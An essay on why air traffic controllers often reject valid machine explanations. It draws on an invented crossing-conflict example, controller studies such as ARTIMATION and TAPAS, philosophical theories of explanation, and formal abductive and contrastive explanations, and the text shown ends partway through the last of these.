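# Why Human Operators Reject Logically Valid Explanations from Machines

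## What an explanation has to do for an operator

Software now advises trained people in many kinds of work where mistakes have serious consequences. It proposes a turn to an air traffic controller, a diagnosis to a doctor, or an alarm response to a security analyst. The operator is the person who must act on the system's output and is responsible for the result. An advisory is the action the system recommends, which the operator may accept, change or refuse.

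Many of these systems also give a reason for the advisory. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice, starts from the common hope that a rationale will let people assess the logic of the advice, instead of following or overriding it according to how well it fits their prior intuitions. Yet operators sometimes reject a reason that is true and from which the advice logically follows.

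The best-documented cases come from air traffic control. Developers have built many decision tools for controllers, but few have reached operations. *Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) attributes this to limited acceptance by controllers, because the tools' workings are hard to understand, they miss constraints of the real job, or they don't fit the way controllers think and work. Acceptance here means willingness to use a tool at all. When researchers measure that willingness by questionnaire, "acceptability" is the better word, and a controller can rate a tool highly and still refuse much of its advice. One display that entered operations at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre in 2024 shows which headings and speeds are safe and leaves the choice to the controller, so there is no single recommendation to justify.

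Researchers often call these arrangements human-machine teaming, which *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term more strictly in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, reserving it for systems that can themselves select and carry out actions under the user's oversight. A system that only advises a controller, who then decides and acts, is an assistant under EASA's definition.

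### The crossing example

The following case is invented. Its figures come from plane geometry, treating tracks as straight and turns as instant.

Two airliners fly at the same level at 480 knots, one eastbound and one northbound. Each is 36 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so without a change they will meet there in four and a half minutes. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the legal minimum separation as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at all times. Because these two aircraft share a level, they must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

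The system considers right turns, in steps of 5 degrees, that would take the eastbound aircraft behind the other. For each turn, it predicts how close the two aircraft will come. When their speeds are equal, that distance is √2 × 36 × sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of the turn. The system discards every turn that leaves less than 5 miles between them and recommends the smallest of the rest.

| Turn | Closest approach, both at 480 knots | Closest approach if the northbound aircraft makes only 430 knots |
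|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4.4 miles | 2.1 miles |
| 15° | 6.6 miles | 4.5 miles |
| 20° | 8.8 miles | 6.9 miles |
| 25° | 11.0 miles | 9.3 miles |

The advisory is therefore a 15-degree turn, which leaves 6.6 miles. Its explanation is that this is the smallest turn that meets the minimum. The controller refuses because she likes a margin of 9 miles. Using the same 5-degree steps, she would turn the aircraft 25 degrees.

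Her figure of 9 is invented, like the others, but controllers do add space of this kind. *An empirically grounded agent based model for modeling directs, conflict detection* (2016) simulates traffic with a safety distance that grows the further ahead the forecast reaches, because controllers leave extra room in case the forecast is wrong. The last column of the table shows the effect of this extra room. If a headwind missing from the system's data holds the northbound aircraft to 430 knots, the advised turn breaks the legal minimum, but hers does not.

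### From a valid explanation to appropriate reliance

Whether the explanation in this case succeeded depends on how we define success: as validity, understanding, agreement, acceptance or appropriate reliance. Each of these can be present without the next.

An explanation is valid if the system's output follows from it, given how the system works. The explanation the controller received is valid because 15 degrees is the only result that fits the 5-degree steps, the 5-mile minimum and the preference for small turns. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what led the system to its output. If the software had also stored a standard 15-degree turn for this crossing and simply looked it up, the sentence about the smallest turn would still lead to 15 degrees under the system's own rule, but it would be wrong about where the number came from. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study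 of AI fact-checking on health questions, allows that even a detailed and faithful explanation may fail to affect the user. It treats plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a given person expects in a given context, as a separate factor in trust.

An operator understands when she can say why the system gave this output and what would have changed it. Suppose a controller does not know that the system chooses turns in 5-degree steps. She reads that 15 degrees is the smallest turn that meets the minimum and wonders why it leaves 6.6 miles instead of 5.0, since a turn of a little over 11 degrees would have been enough. The explanation is valid, but she does not understand it. Real controllers had a similar problem when they watched an experimental rule-based agent called Hawk direct simulated traffic. Procter and colleagues report that the controllers could see every instruction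 Hawk issued but still could not work out why it kept steering one aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation.

Agreement is the operator's judgement that the advice, or the reason given for it, is right. The controller in the crossing example understands that the software would have advised 25 degrees if its minimum had been set to 9 miles, but she thinks 5 miles is the wrong distance to aim for. Controllers responded to Hawk in a similar way. When it marked one aircraft as a constraint on another, they could tell that this was in case the faster aircraft caught up with the slower one, but they called the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing". These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were commenting on traffic they had no duty to control, but they show that people can diagnose a machine's reasoning correctly and think less of the machine because of it.

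An operator accepts an explanation or advisory when she lets it serve as a basis for action, whether or not she believes it. She can also agree with it without accepting it. If her unit were still testing the tool and forbade controllers to base instructions on it, she would have to work out the turn herself, even if she thought 15 degrees was exactly right. Acceptance without agreement is probably more common on a busy shift. With ten other aircraft to look after, she lets the 15 degrees go through while still thinking 25 would have been better.

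None of this guarantees a good decision. Appropriate reliance, in the definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts, means being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. In the headwind example, a controller who accepts the 15-degree turn while the northbound aircraft is making 430 knots has relied on bad advice. The explanation was still valid, because the system did pick the smallest turn that met the minimum on the data it had.

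Experiments can also separate acceptance from discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong, so the result is not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

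Refusal is harder to score. If both aircraft really are flying at 480 knots, the 15-degree turn is legal. A researcher who judges advice by the legal minimum will then count the controller's refusal as a mistake, while a senior colleague who also prefers 9 miles will count it as good controlling. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before they can measure appropriate reliance, and in work like this the operator's standard may be stricter than the software's.

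### Refusing the explanation and refusing the advisory

When the controller presses "reject", she refuses the advisory, but the button doesn't record what she thought of the explanation. In the original version of the case, she rejects both. She agrees that 15 degrees is the smallest turn that meets the minimum, but she doesn't accept this as a reason to issue that turn.

In slightly different circumstances, the controller would refuse only the advisory or only the explanation. She might accept the explanation because she is content with the legal minimum and thinks the smallest turn is the right thing to look for, but refuse the advisory because a pilot has just reported a thunderstorm to the right of the eastbound aircraft. Or she might dismiss the explanation because she thinks the smallest turn is beside the point, but take the advisory because 15 degrees happens to line the aircraft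 up with the place where it should leave her sector.

Many studies record only what people did with a machine's advice, which does not show whether they accepted its explanation. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) had controllers accept or reject each advisory and then rate their agreement with it from 1 to 100. This separates acceptance from agreement, but both measures concern the advisory. The experiment was about strategic conformance, meaning how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the operator's own, and it did not measure whether controllers accepted an explanation.

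Studies that do supply explanations often judge them by the same count of accepted advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared advice on shift plans with and without explanations, and tracked participants' eye movements. Participants said they valued the explanations, and they spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan itself. The number of advice items they accepted did not change significantly, nor did their confidence in their decisions. The paper suggests that the explanation worked as a reassurance cue and that participants did not weigh it as evidence. That may well be right, but the count would also stay the same if participants found the reasons convincing and had already made up their minds about the shifts. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers have to ask participants about the reasons as well as the advice.

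How often operators accept advisories is weak evidence of whether they accept the explanations.

### Time pressure

An operator under time pressure has a deadline and other tasks competing for the same minutes. In the crossing example, the aircraft would meet in four and a half minutes, but the advised 15-degree turn must start within 67 seconds to leave 5 miles of separation. Every ten seconds of delay reduces the separation the turn will produce by about a quarter of a mile.

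The controller could read a paragraph of reasons in a minute if she had nothing else to do, but she also has to watch the rest of her sector and answer pilots who call. Reading the explanation takes time away from the other aircraft, including the time she needs to check whether a third aircraft is in the way of the turn.

Westin built both parts of this into a simulation. Controllers had 15 seconds to answer an advisory while they cleared other aircraft to their exit points, and the traffic ran at four times normal speed. They accepted more advisories when the traffic was more complex. Westin suggests this may be because they did not fully evaluate them. If so, hurried operators may accept advice more readily than those with time to think, and the extra acceptance is weak evidence that the advice was good.

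Opinions differ on when an operator should get an explanation. EASA's concept paper includes timing in its definition of explainability, which is the capability to provide understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The guidance is still being revised, and EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) held that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. It argues that explanations in fast-moving operations mainly improve the operator's understanding of how the system works, which helps later, while the immediate decision depends on what the display shows in real time.

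At least one design for controllers follows that division. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a display that shows planned trajectories, instructions ready to issue, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. It shows the reasoning behind a suggestion only when the controller requests it. Prototypes exist, but the developers have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

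## Air traffic controllers who preferred advice without explanation

In 2022, researchers in Toulouse showed 21 controllers and trainees a series of traffic conflicts, each with a machine's advice on how to resolve it, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without. The experiment was part of ARTIMATION, an EU-funded project on making AI understandable to controllers. Hurter, Degas and colleagues report in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024) that all the experienced controllers preferred the advice alone. The explanations came from the algorithm's own record of its search rather than being made up afterwards.

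### The algorithm and its three displays

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate answers over many rounds. Each candidate is a complete set of trajectories for the aircraft in the conflict, some with added turns. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are, and how many orders the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus a few others to widen the search, then alters and recombines them to make the next round. At the end it returns the best candidate it has found.

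The simplest display, which the researchers call the "black box", showed only this result. It drew each aircraft's proposed route in its own colour, marked the orders along the route in sequence, and showed in yellow the smallest distance between the aircraft. Even this went beyond the controllers' current system, which identifies the conflicting aircraft but offers no solution.

The heat map added the trajectories that the algorithm had tried. Green areas showed where aircraft could safely go and red areas showed where trajectories conflicted, so a controller could see which way each aircraft could turn and how long the turn could be delayed. The storyboard showed the solution's orders in sequence as a series of pictures. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who did not act straight away.

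In the crossing example, the solution-only display would show the eastbound aircraft turning 15 degrees right, with a closest approach of 6.6 miles. The heat map would colour turns of 15 degrees or more green and smaller ones red. The storyboard might show the 20-degree turn as a longer alternative, and the 15-degree turn starting 67 seconds later, which would leave exactly 5 miles between the aircraft at their closest.

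Hurter and colleagues built these displays from data that the algorithm produced while solving the conflict, so the heat map and storyboard accurately show which trajectories it tried and which of them led to conflicts. They show less about why it chose one safe trajectory over another. In the crossing example, the green area would cover both 15 and 25 degrees, but its colour would not show that the software chooses the smallest safe turn. Some of the experts noticed this gap and said they were unsure what parameters the proposals were based on.

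### Procedure and results

The team made its test conflicts from a 2016 traffic recording and set them in a fictitious sector designed by a training centre. Some conflicts were harder because they involved more aircraft or busier surroundings, and three controllers checked the difficulty. Each participant first watched 45 seconds of traffic to understand the situation, then saw one of the displays for up to 60 seconds, with the option to move on after 30. Participants then drew their chosen solution and filled in a questionnaire. They worked through three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up, and the team varied the order so that practice or tiredness would not favour one display.

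The paper's abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but its method section describes 11 experts and 10 students. The second split is probably right, because Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) also report 11 professionals and 10 students in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. Seven of the experts were instructors and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave their training centre for their first posts.

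Scores for individual questions come from nine of the experts, all with more than ten years' experience. Hurter, Degas and colleagues first published the scores in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (2022), and the 2024 paper reprints them. The only figure that differs is the heat map's score for future use, which is 2.33 in the 2022 paper and 2.23 in the 2024 paper. Nine whole-number ratings cannot average 2.23, so the table uses 2.33.

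| Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the solution has been generated (easy) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the solution has been generated (hard) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
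| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

The experts found the bare solution easier to follow, unsurprisingly, since there was less to take in. The heat map and storyboard were supposed to show the reasoning behind the solution, but the experts felt they understood that reasoning about equally well without them. In the hard conflicts, the three average ratings were identical. The controllers were rating their own understanding, and the questionnaire had no question about what would have changed the advice, so a controller could have given a rating of 5 and still been wrong about how the algorithm works.

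The 2022 paper concludes that more explanation increases trust. Its evidence is the rise in average confidence among nine people from 2.89 to 3.22, a total of three points. In the full sample, Hurter and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the displays.

They did find differences in understanding and acceptability. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays were really equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Across all 21 participants, the solution-only display scored higher than the storyboard for understanding (p = 0.030), and higher than both the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001) for acceptability.

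Acceptability ratings depended heavily on experience. The experts rated the solution alone as more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.021) and the storyboard (p = 0.002), while the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The students rated every display as more acceptable than the experts did, and they agreed with the proposed solutions more often, most clearly when they had the heat map.

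In the debriefings, all 11 experts said they preferred the solution alone, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. The 2022 paper reported that preference for eight of nine experts. If those nine are among the 11, one person's answer must differ between the two counts, perhaps that of the expert who liked both. Of the ten students, six favoured the solution-only display for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

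The experts gave even the display they preferred an average of 3.22 for wanting to use it in future, which is barely above neutral.

### The controllers' reasons

The experts preferred the solution-only display mainly for its speed. They said it was straightforward and let them decide sooner, and one remarked that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". It also looked more like the tools they already used.

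Controllers also complained about clutter on the screen. The heat map's coloured areas lay over the radar picture, hiding other information and making it hard to pick out the conflicting trajectories. Controllers read red as a call for immediate action, so they wanted the designers to avoid it. The storyboard contained so much material that participants worried about "cognitive tunnelling", in which a person becomes absorbed in one thing and stops watching the rest. They thought the storyboard would need a second screen.

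Some experts had a deeper objection, to the advice itself. One said he would be reluctant to accept any solution that was not his own, because he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. An explanation could in principle help him by showing how the plan was meant to work. But participants expected that studying a proposal would make them fall behind events elsewhere in the sector.

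The experts also compared the machine's solution with their own and wanted proof that it was better. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers sometimes move several so that no single flight is penalized too much. Students were more inclined to give the two solutions equal weight, although they doubted their own more often than the experts did when the two differed.

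The students who liked the heat map said it left them free to work out their own solution. Participants noted that it let them allow for things the algorithm might have missed, such as turbulence. Used this way, the heat map resembles the Maastricht display, which also leaves the choice to the controller.

The solution-only "black box" display also showed the separation that the advice would produce, so a controller could check the advice without knowing how the algorithm had found it. Cocchioni and colleagues, who draw on both ARTIMATION and its sister project MAHALO, suggest that this figure is enough when time is short. The experts may have preferred the display partly because it already gave them the information they cared about most.

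The brain recordings weakly suggest the opposite. The team used sensors on the head to calculate an "approach-withdrawal" index, which compares alpha-wave activity on the right and left sides of the front of the brain. Hurter and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of greater acceptance. Some of them had previously used a similar index to study how pleasant people find tastes. The experts scored higher with the storyboard than with the solution alone (p = 0.088). The students scored highest with the heat map (p = 0.07 against the storyboard and 0.1 against the solution alone). None of these differences is statistically significant by the usual standard.

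Hurter and colleagues suggest that the recordings capture an instant reaction, before people think about how a display would work on the job, and that operators could come to accept the storyboard. But the index might equally reflect interest in an unfamiliar picture. A controller can find a display attractive and still be right that it would interfere with her work.

### How much the deadline explains

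Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller must decide very quickly. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it did not vary the time available. Every participant viewed each display for 30 to 60 seconds and had no other traffic to control. The experts predicted that they would not have time to read an explanation on a real shift, and their prediction deserves some weight because they know the work well. Testing it would require giving controllers the same explanations under shorter and longer deadlines.

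The single-conflict task probably made explanations look better than they would in operation, since a controller watching a whole sector has less attention to spare. The short training probably had the opposite effect, because participants had little practice with the heat map and storyboard. According to the 2022 paper, these displays were dense and might need longer training. The experts could have been rejecting these particular designs, and a simpler explanation might have fared better.

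Another experiment gives some support to this possibility. When Procter and colleagues marked the aircraft that constrained an agent's choices, the controllers who watched found the marking somewhat helpful. They were less comfortable with Falcon, a more complex agent that planned for all the aircraft together and displayed those plans. One comment described the plans as "a lot to interpret". The controllers were only observing, so they had time to study what they saw.

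Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, question whether the ARTIMATION displays represented different levels of explanation. In their view, the displays revealed progressively more information, which does not guarantee better understanding. They also argue that research in this field usually assumes controllers need explanations. In their own study, they asked controllers whether they need them.

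### When controllers say they want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Each session lasted 2 to 3.5 hours. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector where an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation for each of 11 goals that might lead someone to seek one.

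| Goal | Controllers who needed an explanation, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Record an action and its rationale in a report | 8 |
| Justify a decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Learn new strategies from the system | 6 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the advice | 4 |
| Adjust the advice to improve it | 4 |
| Weigh the effect on another sector | 4 |
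| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Confirm advice they already agree with | None, and 1 on request |

The other two goals were checking that advice is safe and detecting bias, such as a tendency to deal with higher aircraft first. The controllers expressed a strong need for explanations for both. They wanted to know whether there was a good reason for an odd priority and whether the same problem might come up again.

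The result for reports was unanimous, but the controllers were often thinking of help with explaining their own decisions. They wanted the software to cite regulations, replay the traffic, or set out why their choice was the safer one, and two wanted to keep their own point of view in the report. An assistant could do all this without explaining how it had arrived at its advice. The controllers also ranked reports and discussions with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals, and safety as the most important. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

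When the advice matched their own assessment, all eight controllers would accept it and felt little need for an explanation, because they felt they already knew the reason. Some also lost interest in an explanation once they had rejected the advice. One said, "mostly if I reject [the advisory], I don't need explanation". This controller had already decided, and analysing the system's reasons would only take more time. Another said that if he or she was already improving the advice, the problem with it was obvious.

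In the crossing example, the controller has settled on 25 degrees by the time the explanation of the 15-degree turn appears. If she thinks as these two did, she won't read it, however good it is, and so may not notice if she has missed something. Other controllers in the study raised this risk, and one thought an explanation could "completely change" a decision by exposing a gap in the controller's first assessment. But half the group did want explanations when they disagreed with the advice.

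The controllers were similarly split on whether they wanted explanations from a system they distrusted. Five of the eight saw no need for one, and one argued that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation the system gave. Another wanted explanations to become comfortable with the system. If many operators share the sceptical view, explanations will be least effective with those who distrust the system, the group designers most want to persuade.

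Controllers gave all of these answers about an imagined system, so the answers show when they expect to want an explanation. They may want one more or less often when they face a real conflict.

### Explanations before and after the shift

TAPAS, a project coordinated by the Madrid research centre CRIDA, presented working tools to operational staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes one that helped staff plan traffic flows a day ahead and another that helped controllers resolve conflicts within the next ten minutes.

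The planning tool proposed ground delays for flights that would otherwise overload a sector. A neural network chose the delays, and a separate decision tree, trained to imitate the network, gave reasons for and against each choice. The users thought the explanations were appropriate but found more detail than they would consult during operations, such as how the solution developed at each step of the calculation. They expected this detail to be more useful in training and certification.

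Time pressure does not explain that reaction very well, because these users were planning for the following day. They said they would not need many explanations even with a highly automated version of the tool, if it worked. They already trusted CASA, an algorithm run by the European agency EUROCONTROL that allocates delays automatically. CASA solves the problem they give it, although they cannot see how it works.

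The conflict-resolution tool did not explain its choices. It listed the aircraft involved, the time to their closest approach, their predicted separation at that point, and a ranked set of possible instructions. Controllers tried it over three days on an operational platform, using recorded traffic from 2019. They said the information listed was enough, and that with so little time, more would not necessarily have improved their understanding. They had not seen a fuller explanation of the same advice, so their view of whether it would help was also a prediction.

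Even so, the TAPAS controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions resolved the conflict. The ARTIMATION experts were more reluctant to accept solutions that were not their own. The two experiments differed in too many ways to say why, but the TAPAS controllers had to separate live simulated traffic and may have cared more about having a workable solution than the one they would have chosen.

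Valle and colleagues conclude that users need to see a solution's effects more than they need an explanation of it. One of the controllers in the Fennedy interviews similarly asked for an easy way to see the outcome of accepting an advisory. In the crossing example, a preview might show the northbound aircraft passing 6.6 miles away, which the controller could compare at once with the 9 miles she wants.

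Both European projects would move most explanations to training. The TAPAS users appreciated explanations while they were learning how a system worked, but rarely went back to them once they understood its approach. In *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, project coordinator José Manuel Cordero compares the problem to chess, where some moves are obvious and others need a few words of explanation. Beyond a certain point, he argues, an explanation becomes too complex to add anything, and users have to trust the underlying logic.

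The source of that trust is less clear. Cordero argues in his slides for the project, *Explainability and Trust*, that explanations build it in advance, mainly during certification and training. Valle and colleagues put more weight on performance. They argue that users come to trust a system by seeing it solve problems reliably, and can lose that trust quickly after a bad failure. Training usually provides both explanations and practice. TAPAS did not compare people who had trained with explanations against people who had only practised, so its results cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

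## What logical validity guarantees and what it leaves open

The controllers in Toulouse complained about slowness, clutter and the lack of proof that the machine's plan was better than their own. A valid explanation can have all of these faults, because validity means only that the output follows from the stated reasons. Philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about what else an explanation needs, and computer scientists have since faced the same question with explanations they can calculate exactly.

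### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the account that most later philosophers started from. Their "explanandum", E, is the sentence that describes the event in question, and their "explanans" is the set of sentences that account for it. The explanans contains particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. An explanation is a deduction from the two together:

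C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

"Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets four requirements for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the explanans, the set of statements that explain it. The deduction must depend on the laws in the explanans, and the explanans must be true and testable by observation or experiment.

Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly before it rises. Glass and mercury both expand as they warm, mercury more than glass, and heat passes slowly through glass. The tube therefore widens first and the mercury falls, then the mercury expands and rises once the heat reaches it. Anyone who knew these laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted the dip. Hempel and Oppenheim made this kind of predictability a general test of explanations,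 and many everyday explanations fail it. For example, we might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but knowing only about the burst tyre, we could not have predicted that the car would overturn.

In the crossing example, the conditions are the aircraft's speeds and distances, the 5-mile minimum and the 5-degree steps. Plane geometry and the software's rule for choosing a turn serve as the laws, although the rule, unlike a law of nature, could be changed by a programmer. The 15-degree advisory follows, and a controller who knew the rule and the data could have predicted it.

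The requirement of truth is stricter than validity, which for machine explanations means only that the output follows from how the system works. In the headwind case, the software's data imply that a 15-degree turn will keep the aircraft 6.6 miles apart. That is false, so under Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth requirement it cannot explain anything about the traffic. But the software did predict 6.6 miles, and that can still explain why it advised 15 degrees. A controller who reads "this turn meets the minimum" may mistake the result of the software's calculation for a fact about the aircraft.

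### The flagpole and its shadow

Even a deduction from true premises can fail to explain its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard counterexamples, including a flagpole in sunlight. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ, where θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow's length.

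The same law gives h = s × tan θ, so we can deduce the pole's height from its shadow. This deduction meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements too, but the shadow's 10-metre length is not the reason the pole is 10 metres tall.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills made no difference. Salmon wrote that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

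Both faults can occur in an explanation of the 15-degree turn. The formula for closest approach also works backwards, so "the turn is 15 degrees because the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart" is a sound deduction, but it does not show why the software advised that turn. Similarly, if the aircraft meet on a Tuesday, the advisory follows from the true generalization that the software advises 15 degrees for every pair that meets in exactly this way on a Tuesday, but the day of the week had no part in the calculation. No engineer would write such an explanation by hand, but a program that searched the software's past advice for regularities might well produce one.

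Salmon argued that an explanation must cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. This requirement suits machine advice fairly well, because engineers can inspect the steps that produced the advice. But any output has many causes, and someone has to choose which to mention. The 15-degree advisory depended on the radar, the processor, the airlines' timetables and a programmer's preference for small turns.

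### Explanations as answers to why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than a pear, or why he ate it when he could have refused. "He was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the second question, but it doesn't explain why he chose the apple over a pear.

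Van Fraassen therefore identifies a why-question by three things:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the statement the questioner assumes is true. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can count as a reason. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if Pₖ and A are true and the other members of X are false. A must also stand in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives.

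Van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* includes an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson that shows what the relevance relation adds. After a fatal road accident, a doctor might give the cause of death as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as faulty brakes and a town planner as tall shrubs at the bend. All of them may be right, but their answers can't simply be combined into one larger answer, because the planner imagines a clearer road with the same brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines better brakes on the same road.

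Van Fraassen thought relevance also accounts for the flagpole. He tells a story about a man who built a tower to a particular height so that its shadow would cover a terrace at every sunset. If we want to know the man's purpose, the shadow does explain the tower's height.

In the crossing example, the controller's question might be "Why 15 degrees?" A good answer depends on the alternative she has in mind.

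| Alternative | What separates the advisory from it |
|---|---|
| A 10-degree turn | It would leave only 4.4 miles |
| A 25-degree turn | It is safe, but the software picks the smallest safe turn |
| A left turn or a climb | The software considers only right turns |
| Turning the northbound aircraft | The software considers turning only the eastbound one |

Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it favours the topic over its alternatives. "Because it leaves more than 5 miles" favours a turn of 15 degrees over one of 10, but not over one of 25, which leaves 11 miles. The heat map in the Toulouse experiment had the same weakness, since its green area covered every safe turn.

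The controller was told that 15 degrees is the smallest turn that meets the minimum, which explains why the software chose 15 degrees rather than 10 or 25. This is a complete answer if she wants to know how the software arrived at its number. But she may want to know why 15 degrees is a better instruction to give these pilots. In that case, she also needs a reason to prefer smaller turns, such as the shorter route.

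In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises only when the people involved already accept its topic. The controller accepts that the software advised 15 degrees but not that 15 degrees is the right turn, so for her the question of why it is right does not arise. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, similarly distinguishes explanations, which help people understand something they already accept as fact, from arguments, which give them reasons to accept something they doubt. By Walton's test, this controller needs an argument for the smaller turn, and even a faultless account of how the software chose it won't supply one.

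Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory allows too much. If any relation can serve as R, then for any two true statements there is some context in which one explains the other. The fact that it was Tuesday would explain the 15-degree turn to anyone who counted weekdays as relevant. Van Fraassen does say that context selects only among scientifically relevant factors. But Kitcher and Salmon argued that if he adds constraints strong enough to rule out such explanations, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observations, which his philosophy of science rejects.

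Their objection is serious for a general theory of science. It matters less to someone designing a controller's display, who can insist on real causes and still agree with van Fraassen that the causes alone don't determine which ones to show.

### Sufficient inputs and decisive changes

Researchers in formal explainability now compute explanations from a logical description of a model. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. In the formulas below, f is the model, v is the set of values it received, and x is any other possible set of values.

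An abductive explanation is a minimal set A of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in A) → f(x) = f(v)

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of inputs that could change the output if they changed and everything else stayed the same:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A set of inputs is "minimal" if none of them is superfluous. Validity does not require minimality. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) justifies this added requirement by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler accounts, and calls a set that satisfies only the formula a "weak" explanation.

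Suppose a conflict alert in the crossing example has three yes-or-no inputs. x₁ is 1 if the aircraft share a level, x₂ is 1 if their radar tracks lead to a conflict, and x₃ is 1 if their filed flight plans do. The alert sounds when the aircraft share a level and at least one of the forecasts shows a conflict:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and x₃)

Before anyone turns, all three inputs are 1 and the alert is sounding. If x₁ and x₂ stay at 1, the alert will sound whatever the flight plans show. Neither input is enough alone, because if only x₁ is fixed, both forecasts could be clear, and if only x₂ is fixed, the aircraft could be at different levels. So {x₁, x₂} is an abductive explanation, and {x₁, x₃} is another for the same reason.

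Changing x₁ to 0 stops the alert, so {x₁} is a contrastive explanation. Changing only x₂ or only x₃ does not stop it, because the other forecast still shows a conflict. Changing both does, so {x₂, x₃} is the other contrastive explanation.

| Set | Kind | In words |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} | Abductive | They share a level and their radar tracks conflict |
| {x₁, x₃} | Abductive | They share a level and their flight plans conflict |
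| {x₁} | Contrastive | At different levels, there would be no alert |
| {x₂, x₃} | Contrastive | If both forecasts were clear, there would be no alert |

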